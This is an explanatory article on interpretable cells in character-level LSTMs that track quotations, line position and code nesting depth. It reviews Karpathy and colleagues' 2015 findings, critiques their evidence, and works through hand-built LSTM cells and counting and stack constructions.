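# Interpretable cells in character-level LSTMs: quotes, line length and brackets

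## What is a character-level LSTM, and what is one of its cells?

A character-level language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next character of a text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. Some individual numbers in the networks' memory tracked features of the text that a person can name, such as whether a quotation is open, how far along the line the text has come, or how deeply a block of code is indented. The networks learned these features with no labels for quotations, lines or blocks, since the only training signal was the next character.

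The networks with these readable numbers were LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks. Learned multipliers called gates control what enters an LSTM's memory, what stays in it and what comes out. A cell is one coordinate of that memory, tracked from one character to the next.

### Predicting the next character

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), a blog post that preceded the paper, gives a toy example with a four-letter alphabet, h, e, l and o, and the training text "hello". The word provides four training examples: the model should predict "e" after "h", "l" after "he", "l" again after "hel", and "o" after "hell".

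The LSTM takes in one character at a time, encoded as a one-of-K vector, a list of K numbers with one for each distinct character in the text. The number in the current character's position is 1 and the rest are 0. K is 4 in the toy example, 87 for *War and Peace* and 101 for the Linux code.

The network outputs K scores. In Karpathy's example, after reading the first "h", it outputs 1.0 for "h", 2.2 for "e", −3.0 for "l" and 4.1 for "o". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. This gives "o" a probability of about 84% and "e", the right answer, about 12.5%.

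Cross-entropy measures how bad this is by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next character, averaged over the text. Lower is better. Here the loss is −ln 0.125, or about 2.08, which is worse than the 1.39 the network would get by giving each of the four letters 25%. Training computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly that way. After one such step the score for "e" might be 2.3 instead of 2.2, and training repeats the step many times. An even guess over the 87 characters of *War and Peace* gives a loss of 4.47. The best LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on the novel reached 1.08 on text held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one third for the right character.

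### Why recent characters are not enough

In the word "Hello", the first "l" is followed by another "l" and the second by "o", so a predictor that uses only the current character can't get both right.

The cheapest remedy is a longer window. An n-gram model uses a fixed number of preceding characters and nothing else. Goldberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, a reply to Karpathy's post, builds one by counting: for every history of, say, four characters, count how often each character came next in a large text, and divide by the total. After "ello" the likely candidates are a space, a comma, or the "w" of "mellow", and a fifth character of history would help to choose between them. (The numbering varies. In the textbook usage of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, an n-gram model has n−1 preceding items to go on, but the "20-gram"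 model of Karpathy and colleagues has 20.)

Goldberg's count-based models produced passable imitation Shakespeare with only seven to ten characters of history. They did much worse on Linux code. Even with 20 characters of history, the brackets and indentation in the output were far from correct.

A predictor that sees only the last 20 characters lacks information it needs for some predictions. The *War and Peace* file starts a new line about every 70 characters. Once a line has run for more than 20, the window contains no newline, so the predictor can't distinguish position 30, where a line break is very unlikely, from position 68, where one is due. It would need to count the characters since the last newline. In the C code of the Linux kernel, the brace that closes a block comes tens to hundreds of characters after the one that opens it, often with other blocks nested inside. To predict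 the closing brace well, a model needs to keep track of which blocks are still open. For a closing quotation mark, it only needs to know whether a quotation is open, but the opening mark may be several sentences back.

The missing information is small but lies too far back in the text. Widening the window works poorly because the number of possible histories multiplies with every added character, and most long histories never occur twice. Goldberg notes that one could add the information by hand, for instance by recording with each history whether a bracket is open, but this takes human thought for every such fact. The LSTM seemed to have learned it from the text alone, which is what impressed Goldberg about Karpathy's results.

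### From recurrent networks to the LSTM

A recurrent network replaces the window with a vector of numbers that it updates at each character. In the plain version, this vector is the hidden state h. The network multiplies the current input and the previous h by learned weights, adds the results, and applies tanh, which squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. It passes the new h to the softmax and to the next step, so h can in principle hold information from the beginning of the text.

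In practice, plain recurrent networks are hard to train for this. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives two reasons. First, the network has to use the same numbers to make the present prediction and to carry information for later ones. Second, the training signal is multiplied at each step as it travels back through time from an error to its cause. If every step multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 characters.

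The LSTM was first designed to address that second difficulty. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) gave each memory cell a connection to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0, so that its content and the training signal could pass through time without shrinking. They added an input gate to protect the content from irrelevant inputs, and an output gate to protect the rest of the network from irrelevant content. Their cell had no way to empty itself, so its value could grow without limit on an endless stream of text. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) therefore added a forget gate, which lets a cell learn to reset itself.

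The version that Karpathy and colleagues used has all three gates. Write x for the input at the current step, h_prev and c_prev for the two vectors left over from the previous step, σ for the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and * for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Leaving out constant terms, the equations are:

```
i = σ(W_i · [x, h_prev])        input gate
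f = σ(W_f · [x, h_prev])        forget gate
o = σ(W_o · [x, h_prev])        output gate
g = tanh(W_g · [x, h_prev])     candidate value
c = f * c_prev + i * g          cell state
h = o * tanh(c)                 hidden state
```

Each cell has its own i, f, o and g, and each is a single number. The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of its old value that the cell keeps. The candidate g, between −1 and 1, is the new value computed at the current step, and the input gate i sets how much of it the cell adds. The output gate o sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives.

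Two steps of one cell, with invented numbers, show how these fit together. Suppose the cell holds 0.10 when an opening quotation mark arrives, and suppose the weights are such that this character produces f = 0.05, i = 0.95, g = 0.98 and o = 0.90. Then

c = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.936
h = 0.90 × tanh(0.936) = 0.66

The old value has gone and a high one has replaced it. The next character is an ordinary letter, with f = 0.99, i = 0.02, g = −0.60 and o = 0.10:

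c = 0.99 × 0.936 + 0.02 × (−0.60) = 0.915
h = 0.10 × tanh(0.915) = 0.07

The candidate was strongly negative this time, but the input gate was almost shut and the cell hardly moved.

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, point out that repeating this update makes c a weighted sum of all the candidates so far. Each candidate's weight is the input gate's value when the candidate was written, multiplied by the value of every forget gate since. In the example, the quotation mark's weight is 0.95 when it arrives and 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 one character later. After 50 more characters, it would be 0.57 at f = 0.99 but 0.89 at f = 0.999. Long memory in an LSTM therefore depends on forget gates that stay very close to 1.

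### Cell state and hidden state

In the second step of the example, c stayed above 0.9 while h fell from 0.66 to 0.07. The cell stores its value in the cell state c, and the output gate controls how much of it passes into the hidden state h. Only h reaches the softmax, the layer above, or the gates at the next step. A plot of h can therefore look blank while the cell still holds its value, but that value doesn't affect any prediction until the output gate opens.

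The two 2015 publications sometimes plot different quantities. The paper's examples colour the text by tanh(c), while the first pictures in Karpathy's blog post colour it by h.

h and c also differ in range. Each coordinate of h lies between −1 and 1, but c has no such bound because a cell with an open forget gate can keep adding candidates.

### Layers, the training window and the GRU

Most of the networks in the 2015 study had more than one layer of cells. The first layer reads the characters, the second takes the first layer's h as its input x, and only the top layer's h feeds the softmax. Karpathy and colleagues tried one, two and three layers. Their single-layer LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells, and they sized the deeper networks to match these in number of weights. Two layers were consistently better than one, but adding a third gave mixed results.

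The study used truncated backpropagation, which sends the error signal back only 100 characters at each training step, because sending it back to the start of a text millions of characters long would take far too much computation. No training step directly linked an error to a cause more than 100 characters earlier, and many matching braces are further apart than that. A trained cell can still keep its value over longer distances, as long as its forget gate stays open.

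Later comparisons also involve the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no separate cell state or output gate, so a single vector, h, is both its memory and its output. A gate, z, sets how far h moves at each step from its old value towards a new candidate, so the new value is (1 − z) times the old plus z times the candidate. A second gate, r, sets how much of the old h goes into making the candidate. Because z controls both writing and forgetting, each coordinate of h holds a weighted average of past candidates, whereas an LSTM cell holds a sum.

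### Why look at one coordinate?

A neural network need not store a nameable fact in a single coordinate. In some layers the coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole vector, undo the rotation in the weights applied to it, and get a network with different coordinates but identical behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks represent features as directions, describes such a layer as having a non-privileged basis. There is no reason to expect the layer's individual coordinates to mean anything.

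An LSTM's memory is different because the gates multiply it coordinate by coordinate. Suppose a network split its record of being inside a quotation evenly between cells 7 and 12. Any character that shut cell 12's forget gate, for whatever reason, would erase half the record. The split works only if the two cells' gates move together, and keeping the record in one cell avoids the problem. In the weighted-sum formula, each cell has its own weights over the past and so its own history of what it kept. The tanh functions also favor individual cells, because they act on each coordinate separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) confirms that such functions single out the coordinate axes, and activations may then cluster along them.

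Work by Levy and colleagues also suggests that this coordinate-wise memory accounts for most of an LSTM's performance. They removed parts of word-level LSTMs, retrained them on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy (lower is better). The full medium-sized model scored 83.9. Making the candidate g a linear function of the current word, with no access to h_prev, improved the score slightly to 80.5. Removing the gates and the memory they control worsened it to 140.9.

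The cells in a layer still depend on one another. Each cell stores and adds to its own value separately, but its gates depend on all of h_prev, and so on every other cell in the layer whose output gate was open. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not assume that each cell would store one fact either. They grouped cells into blocks with shared gates because they considered a single cell poorly suited to storing a distributed input. In the 2015 networks each cell had its own gates, which encourages the network to store a fact in one coordinate but does not force it to. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the same point about privileged bases in general, that features often do not line up with the coordinates even where the architecture encourages it.

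## Which cells did the 2015 study find, and how?

Karpathy first showed the readable cells near the end of the blog post, which he published on 21 May 2015 and which is mostly about the text that character-level networks can generate. The paper with Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei followed in June, and appeared in 2016 in the workshop track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The two publications show similar pictures but describe different networks trained on very different amounts of text.

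### The networks

Karpathy's largest training text for the post was 474 MB of C code, containing every source and header file in the Linux repository on GitHub. The networks trained on it had three layers and about 10 million weights, and took a few days to train. The code they generated was well indented and opened and closed its brackets correctly, but it often used variables that it had never declared. Another network, trained on a geometry book written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, began a proof and ended it as a lemma. Karpathy's explanation was that the start of the proof was too far back for the network to keep track of what it had opened. The samples suggested that these networks tracked brackets and indentation, within limits, and the next step was to look for where in the network this happened.

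The paper had a sharper question. It is easy to write down by hand a set of weights that makes an LSTM cell record whether a quotation is open. It is less obvious that training on real text would ever arrive at such weights, because gradient descent may settle on something else and truncated backpropagation hides the longer dependencies. As far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had yet shown such a cell in a network trained on real-world data. (They did credit Hermans and Schrauwen, who in 2013 had studied how character-level recurrent networks close parentheses.)

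They chose two texts that differ sharply in structure. *War and Peace* (3,258,246 characters) is almost pure English prose, while the Linux kernel source (6,206,996 characters) is almost all syntax. They shuffled the kernel's files into random order before joining them. They did not use the usual benchmark texts, including a 100 MB extract of Wikipedia, because these mix ordinary language with markup. From each text they kept back a little over 300,000 characters for testing.

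The Linux text in the paper is about 1/76 as long as the one in the post, and the networks are smaller too. The largest had about 1.3 million weights, as many as a single-layer LSTM with 512 cells. Karpathy and colleagues trained 66 networks: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one, two and three layers at up to four sizes. They took their pictures of cells from the best LSTM on each text. Judging by test loss, that was a three-layer network for *War and Peace* and a two-layer network for Linux. The number of cells per layer can be estimated from the number of weights as roughly 240 for *War and Peace* and 310 for Linux, so the examples came from about 700 and 600 cells respectively.

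### Colouring text by one cell

To find an interpretable cell, a researcher feeds a passage to the trained network one character at a time and records one cell's value after each character. The researcher then prints the passage with each character coloured by the cell's value and looks for a pattern. To examine another cell, the researcher prints the same passage again with that cell's values.

In the paper, the colour stands for tanh(c), with red for −1 and blue for +1. The tanh squashes the unbounded c to fit a colour scale, but it also hides changes when c is far from zero. If c falls from 4 to 2, tanh(c) only falls from 0.999 to 0.964, and the two colours look the same. A cell could therefore be counting while the picture shows a solid block of blue.

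The post's first pictures, from a network trained on Wikipedia, show the hidden state h instead, with green for high and blue for low. A cell that looks "off" in them may still hold its value, because a closed output gate keeps that value out of h. Karpathy made the pictures using validation text, which the network had not trained on. Under each character they also list the network's five most likely guesses for the next character, with darker red for higher probability. *LSTM Practical Intuition*, a walkthrough of these pictures by the training company SuperDataScience, follows the guesses through two web addresses. After the first "w" of "www", the network gives another "w" a high probability. After the full stop, no guess has a high probability, because almost any site name could follow. In an address ending in "co.il", the top guesses fit "com" at first and then "co.uk", and the "i" is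 not among the five.

### Picking the examples

Neither publication describes a procedure for choosing the cells. Karpathy presents the four Wikipedia examples as cells he found interesting or interpretable, and adds that many others are not. Neither publication lists the cells examined, gives a rule for when a pattern counts as clear, or reports that a second person independently labelled the same pictures.

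Karpathy and colleagues set out to verify that interpretable cells exist in networks trained on real text, and a handful of clear cases is enough for that, however they were found. But they also write that some cells track quotes and comments "reliably", which is a claim about how often the cells are right. They report no such score for any cell, though a short script could have labelled each of the 300,000 test characters as inside or outside a quotation and counted how often the quote cell's activity matched the label. Readers can judge only from the pictured passage, and if a passage contains a single quotation, one cell among 700 might rise and fall at about the right places by luck.

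The pictures also don't show whether the network uses the cell. Karpathy writes that the LSTM is "likely using this neuron to remember if it is inside a URL", which is a reasonable guess, but a picture only shows that the cell's value correlates with being inside a URL. An ablation would test this directly by holding the cell at zero, running the text again, and checking whether the predictions that depend on being inside a URL get worse. Neither the post nor the paper includes one. Karpathy called these readings "slightly hand-wavy", since the hidden state is large and mostly distributed over many coordinates.

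### Cells in *War and Peace*

One cell tracks the position in the line. Karpathy and colleagues describe it as starting each line at a high value and decaying slightly with every character until the next newline resets it. They connect it with the prediction of line breaks. Position alone isn't enough to predict a break, because breaks have to fall between words. Even at position 68, where a break is due, the right prediction in the middle of a long word is another letter.

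SuperDataScience describes the line cell the other way round, as becoming active towards the end of the line. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary. If the sign of every candidate value written to a cell is reversed, along with the sign of every weight applied to its output, the network makes exactly the same predictions, but the cell's value rises where it used to fall. The information is in the steady change along the line and the jump at the end. Similarly, "on" and "off" in the rest of the catalogue only mean that the cell's value is towards one end of its range or the other.

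A second cell turns on inside quotations. Its value rises at the opening quotation mark, stays high through the quoted text, and drops at the closing mark. *War and Peace* has long stretches of dialogue, so such a cell is often active. Unlike the line cell, it has to hold only two levels, but it holds them over passages that vary widely in length, and the ordinary letters between the marks don't need to change its value.

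### Cells in the Linux code

In C, the word `if` is followed by a condition in parentheses and then by the code to run when the condition is true. One cell in the Linux network is on only for the condition. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Stanford lecture by Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025) that reproduces the paper's pictures, labels it the "if statement cell", which is a little too broad. Karpathy and colleagues locate its activity in the parenthesis after the `if`, and SuperDataScience notes that it stops once the body begins. Switching off at the next closing parenthesis would not always be correct. In `if (is_ready(dev) && count > 0)`, the first one closes the call to `is_ready`, and the condition continues after it. A score would have shown how often the cell switched off too early in cases like this.

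Another cell is on inside both strings and comments. In C, a string sits between quotation marks and is part of the program, while a comment sits between `/*` and `*/` and the compiler ignores it. Both tend to contain English words to which the rules of C don't apply. That may be why one cell covers both, although Karpathy and colleagues offer no explanation. Because the cell is on in either case, the network needs other information to predict whether the stretch will end with a quotation mark or `*/`.

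The depth cell has more than two levels. It turns on more strongly as the indentation of a block increases, in the description by Karpathy and colleagues. Fei-Fei and colleagues call it a "code depth cell", and SuperDataScience takes it to follow how deeply an expression is nested. These are three different properties. Indentation is the white space at the start of a line, the depth of a block is the number of braces still open, and the depth of an expression is the number of parentheses still open. In tidy code the first two nearly always rise and fall together, so a picture of tidy code can't tell them apart. Two small cases would separate the three:

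```
if (ready)
        start(dev);

x = f(g(h(y)));
```

The second line is indented further, but no brace is open. The last line has three open parentheses by the time it reaches `y`, and no indentation. A cell that follows indentation should rise on the second line and stay flat on the last. A cell that follows braces should stay flat on both, and one that follows parentheses should rise and fall within the last line. Another test would be to strip the indentation from a file, leave the braces alone, and see whether the cell still responds. Karpathy and colleagues report no such experiment, so "indentation" is best read as their description of what they saw, not as a tested claim about which of the three the network computes.

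The published pictures also include a cell that nobody could interpret. The lecture by Fei-Fei and colleagues shows an unlabeled cell before its five labeled ones, and SuperDataScience presents one as a cell whose purpose people can't identify. Most cells are like this, since Karpathy estimated that about 5% were interpretable. However, one picture is weak evidence that a cell has no simple meaning. A cell that tracks web addresses would look inactive on any page without one, and a cell that encodes a fact jointly with several other cells would look like noise on every page.

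### Cells in Wikipedia

The post's other four examples come from the Wikipedia network, which Karpathy trained on 96 MB of raw articles. These articles are full of web addresses and links written in double square brackets, such as `[[Antioch]]`, and all four cells respond to this markup. Karpathy and colleagues avoided Wikipedia in the paper because it mixes text with markup.

The first cell is high inside web addresses and low outside them. The second is high inside double brackets, and rises only at the second `[`. This is correct because a single bracket in Wikipedia's markup opens a different kind of link, to an outside page, and the first `[` could begin either kind. To rise at the second bracket, the cell needs information that one bracket has already appeared. Karpathy suspected that a different cell supplies this information, but did not look for that cell.

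A third cell appears to change linearly from the opening of a double bracket to its close. It resembles the line counter from *War and Peace*, but lines in the novel all end at about the same position, so a character count is a good guide to when the break will come. Links have no standard length, so the position inside the brackets can at most make some characters a bit more or less likely. Karpathy suggested this use, adding "perhaps?" at the end.

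The fourth cell is mostly inactive over the text and drops sharply right after the first "w" of "www". Karpathy guessed that it helps the network count the w's and so predict whether another "w" or the site name comes next. Of all the examples, this cell is the easiest to replace, because a model that sees only the last four characters could count to three just as well. The cell is therefore interpretable, but it isn't evidence of long memory.

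### A quotation longer than the training window

The most surprising observation is that the quote cell stays on through a quotation of about 230 characters in the pictured passage from *War and Peace*, although the error signal travelled back only 100 characters in training. The network therefore could not have learned from any single training step that the opening mark of such a long quotation mattered for the closing one. Karpathy and colleagues also saw cells stay on through long comment blocks.

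They hypothesise that the cells first developed on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalised to longer ones. This makes sense for quotations, because the cell does the same thing at any length. It goes high at the opening mark, stays high through the letters and drops at the closing mark. But a cell that works on short quotations may not work on long ones. If it keeps 99% of its value at each character, it still has 37% after 100 characters, which may be enough, but only 10% after 230. To track a quotation that long, the cell must either lose its value much more slowly than short quotations require or have it restored along the way.

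Long quotations may also have helped more than the hypothesis allows. In the usual form of truncated backpropagation, as Fei-Fei and colleagues describe it, the network carries its hidden state from one stretch of text to the next, and only the error signal stops at the boundary. If the 2015 networks worked this way, many stretches would have begun inside a quotation with the quote cell already high. An error at the closing mark could then have adjusted the gates within that stretch to better preserve the high value, although the network would still have had to learn the effect of an opening mark from short quotations.

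The post contains some indirect evidence that the network learned to close short quotations before longer ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Karpathy generated text from a *War and Peace* network every 100 training steps. The sample at step 300 has one properly closed quotation, made of two invented words, and further down a closing mark with no opening mark. By step 1200 the quotations contain several real words, and a closed one precedes "he repeated". These are single samples, however, and they show the network's output, not its cells. Coloured pictures of the same quote cell at successive points in training would show whether it learned to hold its value for 30 characters before it could do so for 230, but neither publication has any.

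## How can a single cell track a quote, a line or a nesting level?

Karpathy and colleagues leave finding the weights of a quote cell as a "simple exercise". The three cells below are solutions to that exercise and to the equivalent ones for lines and braces. Their weights come from arithmetic rather than training, so they show what one LSTM cell can do, but not how the 2015 networks did it.

### A quote cell

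Many texts use the same straight mark to open and to close a quotation. The cell therefore can't simply go high at a quote mark, and has to reverse whatever it holds. Let c be near +1 inside a quotation and near −1 outside, and let q be 1 if the current character is a quote mark and 0 if not. These weights work:

```
Constructed quote cell (not from a trained model)

f = σ(10 − 20q)        0.99995 on other characters, 0.00005 on a quote mark
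i = σ(−10 + 20q)       0.00005 on other characters, 0.99995 on a quote mark
o = σ(10)              0.99995 always
g = tanh(−5 · h_prev)  the opposite sign to the old value
```

On a quote mark, g replaces the old value, and on any other character the cell keeps what it has. Since the output gate is always open, h_prev is almost exactly tanh of the old c and has the same sign, which the factor −5 reverses. Here is the cell on the text `"Go," he`, starting from c = −1:

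| Character | f | i | g | New c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | +0.999 | +0.999 |
| `G` | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.999 | +0.999 |
| `o` | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.999 | +0.999 |
| `,` | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.999 | +0.999 |
| `"` | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| space | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | +0.999 | −0.999 |

The factor has to be well above 1 because tanh shrinks the value on its way out of the cell and again on its way back in. With a factor of 1, the cell would go from 1 to −0.64 at the first quote mark and to 0.51 at the second, and keep shrinking toward zero. With a factor of 5, each flip pushes the value back toward 1 or −1. If c has decayed to 0.10 during a long quotation, the closing mark takes it to −0.46 and the next opening mark to +0.97. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, prove the more general result that a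 steep enough tanh function can have two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. In the quote cell the unstable point is zero. A cell at exactly zero would stay there, since tanh(0) = 0, so something has to set c to −1 at the start of the text.

The flip is an instance of parity, a standard test problem in which a model must tell whether the number of marks so far is odd or even. Trained LSTMs can learn to solve it. In the length-generalization tests of *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), the LSTM and a plain recurrent network both scored 100% on parity, while three versions of the transformer scored about 50%, which is chance.

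### Holding a quotation for 230 characters

The quote cell in the 2015 pictures stayed on for about 230 characters. If the input gate is fully shut and the forget gate stays at f, the fraction of the cell's value that remains after 230 steps is f²³⁰. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) describes this decay with a time constant, T = −1/ln f, which is the number of steps the value takes to fall to 37% of where it started.

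| Forget gate f | Time constant (characters) | Left after 230 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.00000000003 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.99995 | 20,000 | 0.99 |

A forget gate of 0.9 is therefore too low for this job, and even 0.99 is marginal. A time constant of 230 characters needs an input of about 5.4 to the gate's sigmoid. Karpathy and colleagues started training with every weight between −0.08 and 0.08, which puts the forget gates near 0.5. A new network therefore loses about half of its memory at each character, and training had to raise some of the gates far above their starting values.

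Keeping the input gate almost closed matters just as much. On ordinary letters inside a quotation, the constructed cell's candidate g is close to −0.999, so any input the gate lets through pushes c towards the wrong value. At i = 0.00005 this leak is harmless: after 230 characters, c is 0.98 instead of 0.99. At f = 0.99 and i = 0.01, c would fall to 0.10 after about 70 characters. Separate opening and closing marks avoid this problem, because the cell can store +1 at the opening mark and −1 at the closing mark, and g can be zero everywhere else.

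Long memories of this kind are rare in trained networks. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured how quickly earlier context stopped affecting each unit of a character-level LSTM, by comparing the unit's activations on the same text after different beginnings. The difference in activation disappeared in under 3 characters for more than 63% of the units, and lasted more than 10 characters for fewer than 15%. In the slowest unit, the difference took 50 characters to halve, and at that rate about 4% would remain after 230. However, this was a different network from Karpathy's, and if an event in the text resets a cell, the cell will appear to have a short memory in this test even if it can otherwise hold a value indefinitely.

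Ordinary training may also produce too few slow units. Mahto and colleagues fixed the time constants in a word-level LSTM in advance, setting a few to thousands of words. The model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank improved from 61.4 to 59.7, with most of the gain on rare words.

### A line cell

The line cell has to jump to a high value at each newline and then fall. It jumps if f is near 0 and both i and g are near 1 on the newline character, which puts c at about 1. It can then fall in at least two ways.

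```
Constructed line cells (not from a trained model), on characters other than newline

Subtraction:      f = 1      i = 0.0126    g = −1    c loses 0.0126 each time
Multiplication:   f = 0.97   i = 0                   c loses 3% of what is left
```

The step of 0.0126 makes the two cells meet at position 70, where a line of *War and Peace* usually ends.

| Position in line | c, subtraction | c, multiplication | tanh(c), subtraction | tanh(c), multiplication |
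|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 35 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Karpathy and colleagues write that their line cell starts high and slowly decays. Taken literally, this means the cell multiplies, but most people would describe a subtracting cell the same way. On a coloured page, both fade from the same blue to almost white and jump back at the newline. They differ in the middle of the line, by 0.18 at position 35, but a reader who sees only one has nothing to compare it with. The shape of the fade doesn't show which kind of cell it is either, because tanh would make a subtracting cell that starts from 3 instead of 1 look flat for much of the line.

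We could tell whether the cell subtracts or multiplies from the exact values of c used to draw the picture. Successive values have a constant difference if the cell subtracts and a constant ratio if it multiplies. We could also test the cell on a line of 140 characters, where c would fall to −0.76 if the cell subtracts but level off just above zero, at 0.01, if it multiplies.

The subtracting cell is also more useful for predicting line breaks, which depend on the last few positions. Between positions 60 and 70, it changes by 0.13 and the multiplying cell by only 0.04. For the multiplying cell to change the network's predictions by the same amount, its output weights would have to be about three times as large.

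### A depth cell

For nested braces, the cell can add a fixed amount at each opening brace and take it away again at each closing one.

```
Constructed depth cell (not from a trained model)

f = 1 always
i = 1 on { and }, 0 on everything else
g = +0.5 on {, −0.5 on }
```

On `{ a { b } c }`, c goes to 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and back to 0, and the letters leave it alone. The levels of c are evenly spaced at any depth. The rest of the network doesn't receive c, however, but tanh(c), and there the levels crowd together:

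| Open braces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| tanh(c) | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

The cell's value changes by 0.46 when the number of open braces goes from zero to one, but by less than 0.01 when it goes from five to six. To predict whether a file can end at a given point, the network only needs to distinguish zero open braces from any other number, which is the easiest distinction to make from this cell. To indent the next line correctly, it needs the exact depth, which this cell would indicate unreliably beyond about four levels.

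The blur does not affect the count itself. When the braces close, c comes back down in the same even steps. A smaller step reduces the crowding. With 0.1 per brace, the first four levels give 0.10, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.38. But a small error in c is then a larger fraction of the gap between levels.

### Why several kinds of bracket need more than a counter

With one kind of bracket, only the number of open brackets affects what may come next. With two kinds, their order matters too. After `([` the square bracket must close first, and after `[(` the round one must. Two counters, one for each kind, would both be at 1 in either case. They would also accept the ill-formed `([)]`, since both counts return to zero. C code often mixes three kinds, as in `{ f(a[i]); }`. With three kinds and five brackets open, there are 243 possible orders, but three counters can distinguish only 21 combinations.

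To know which bracket has to close next, a network needs a stack, a memory that records the open brackets in order and returns the most recent one first. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, show how an LSTM's gates can implement one, provided that the nesting never goes deeper than some limit m. They divide the cells into m slots, one for each level. At an opening bracket, the input gates open only in the first empty slot, so the bracket's code is stored there. At a closing bracket, the forget gates shut only in the last full slot and the empty ones after it, which erases the most recent bracket. The output gates hide the slots before the last full one, so that the softmax can read which bracket has to close next.

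With k kinds of bracket and up to m levels of nesting, this takes 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m cells, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For three kinds and five levels that is 25 cells, a small part of a layer of 300. Hewitt and colleagues also prove that no other method can use fewer units, apart from a constant factor. They then trained LSTMs of exactly the size the formula gives, with 2 to 128 kinds of bracket and up to 3 or 5 levels. After 20 million training symbols, the networks chose the closing bracket with an error below 0.0001 on strings longer than any in training.

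No single cell in this design stores the nesting depth. A cell in the third slot, for example, would be on only while a third-level bracket of certain kinds was open. If someone coloured text by that cell's activation, the cell would probably look like a detector for one nesting level.

A single number could in principle hold an entire stack in its digits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a known construction that adds a 0 to the stack by dividing the number by 4 and adding 1/4. A 32-bit number runs out of precision after about 15 of these steps, and Weiss and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such delicate arithmetic.

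### What the gates did in the 2015 networks

Karpathy and colleagues measured how open the gates of their trained networks were on the test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. For each gate, they plotted the fraction of time it spent in each state.

Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so no cell worked in a purely feed-forward way by discarding its memory at every character. No output gate was always open or always shut.

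These results fit the readable cells well. All three constructed cells would count as near-integrators, since the quote cell shuts its forget gate only at quote marks, the line cell only at newlines and the depth cell never. But 0.9 is a loose threshold. A gate that stayed at 0.91 would always count as right-saturated but keep less than 0.01% of a value over 100 characters. The multiplying line cell, at 0.97, would also pass as a near-perfect integrator, although it works by forgetting. We would need forget gate values to three or four decimal places to know which cells in the 2015 paper could track a quotation for 230 characters.

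In all their models, Karpathy and colleagues found that the first layer's gates were seldom saturated (close to fully open or fully shut), while those in the higher layers often were. They could not explain this difference. In a three-layer GRU, the first layer's reset gates r were almost never above 0.9 and its update gates z almost never below 0.1, which they took to mean that the layer barely used its previous hidden state.

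That reading is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. An update gate above 0.1 replaces at least a tenth of the old value at each character, which rules out long memory, but a gate at 0.3 would still keep some information from the last few characters. A layer like that could be combining letters into slightly larger units while the layers above handle long-term storage. This is a guess that no experiment in the 2015 study tests.

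### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU can't

The depth cell is a counter, and Weiss and colleagues explain why the LSTM is well suited to building one. They compare networks with a simple machine that has a finite number of states and a few counters. It can raise a counter by a fixed amount, lower it, or leave it alone, and it can check whether the counter is at zero. One LSTM cell can do all of this with its gates fully open or fully shut:

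| Operation | f | i | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 1 | 0 | any |
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

Extreme settings like these are fairly robust, because a sigmoid hardly changes when its input is already large. The depth cell's half-steps would need either a candidate or an input gate of 0.5, which is less stable than a full step of 1. But full steps crowd the values of tanh(c) closer together, since one open brace already gives 0.76 and two give 0.96.

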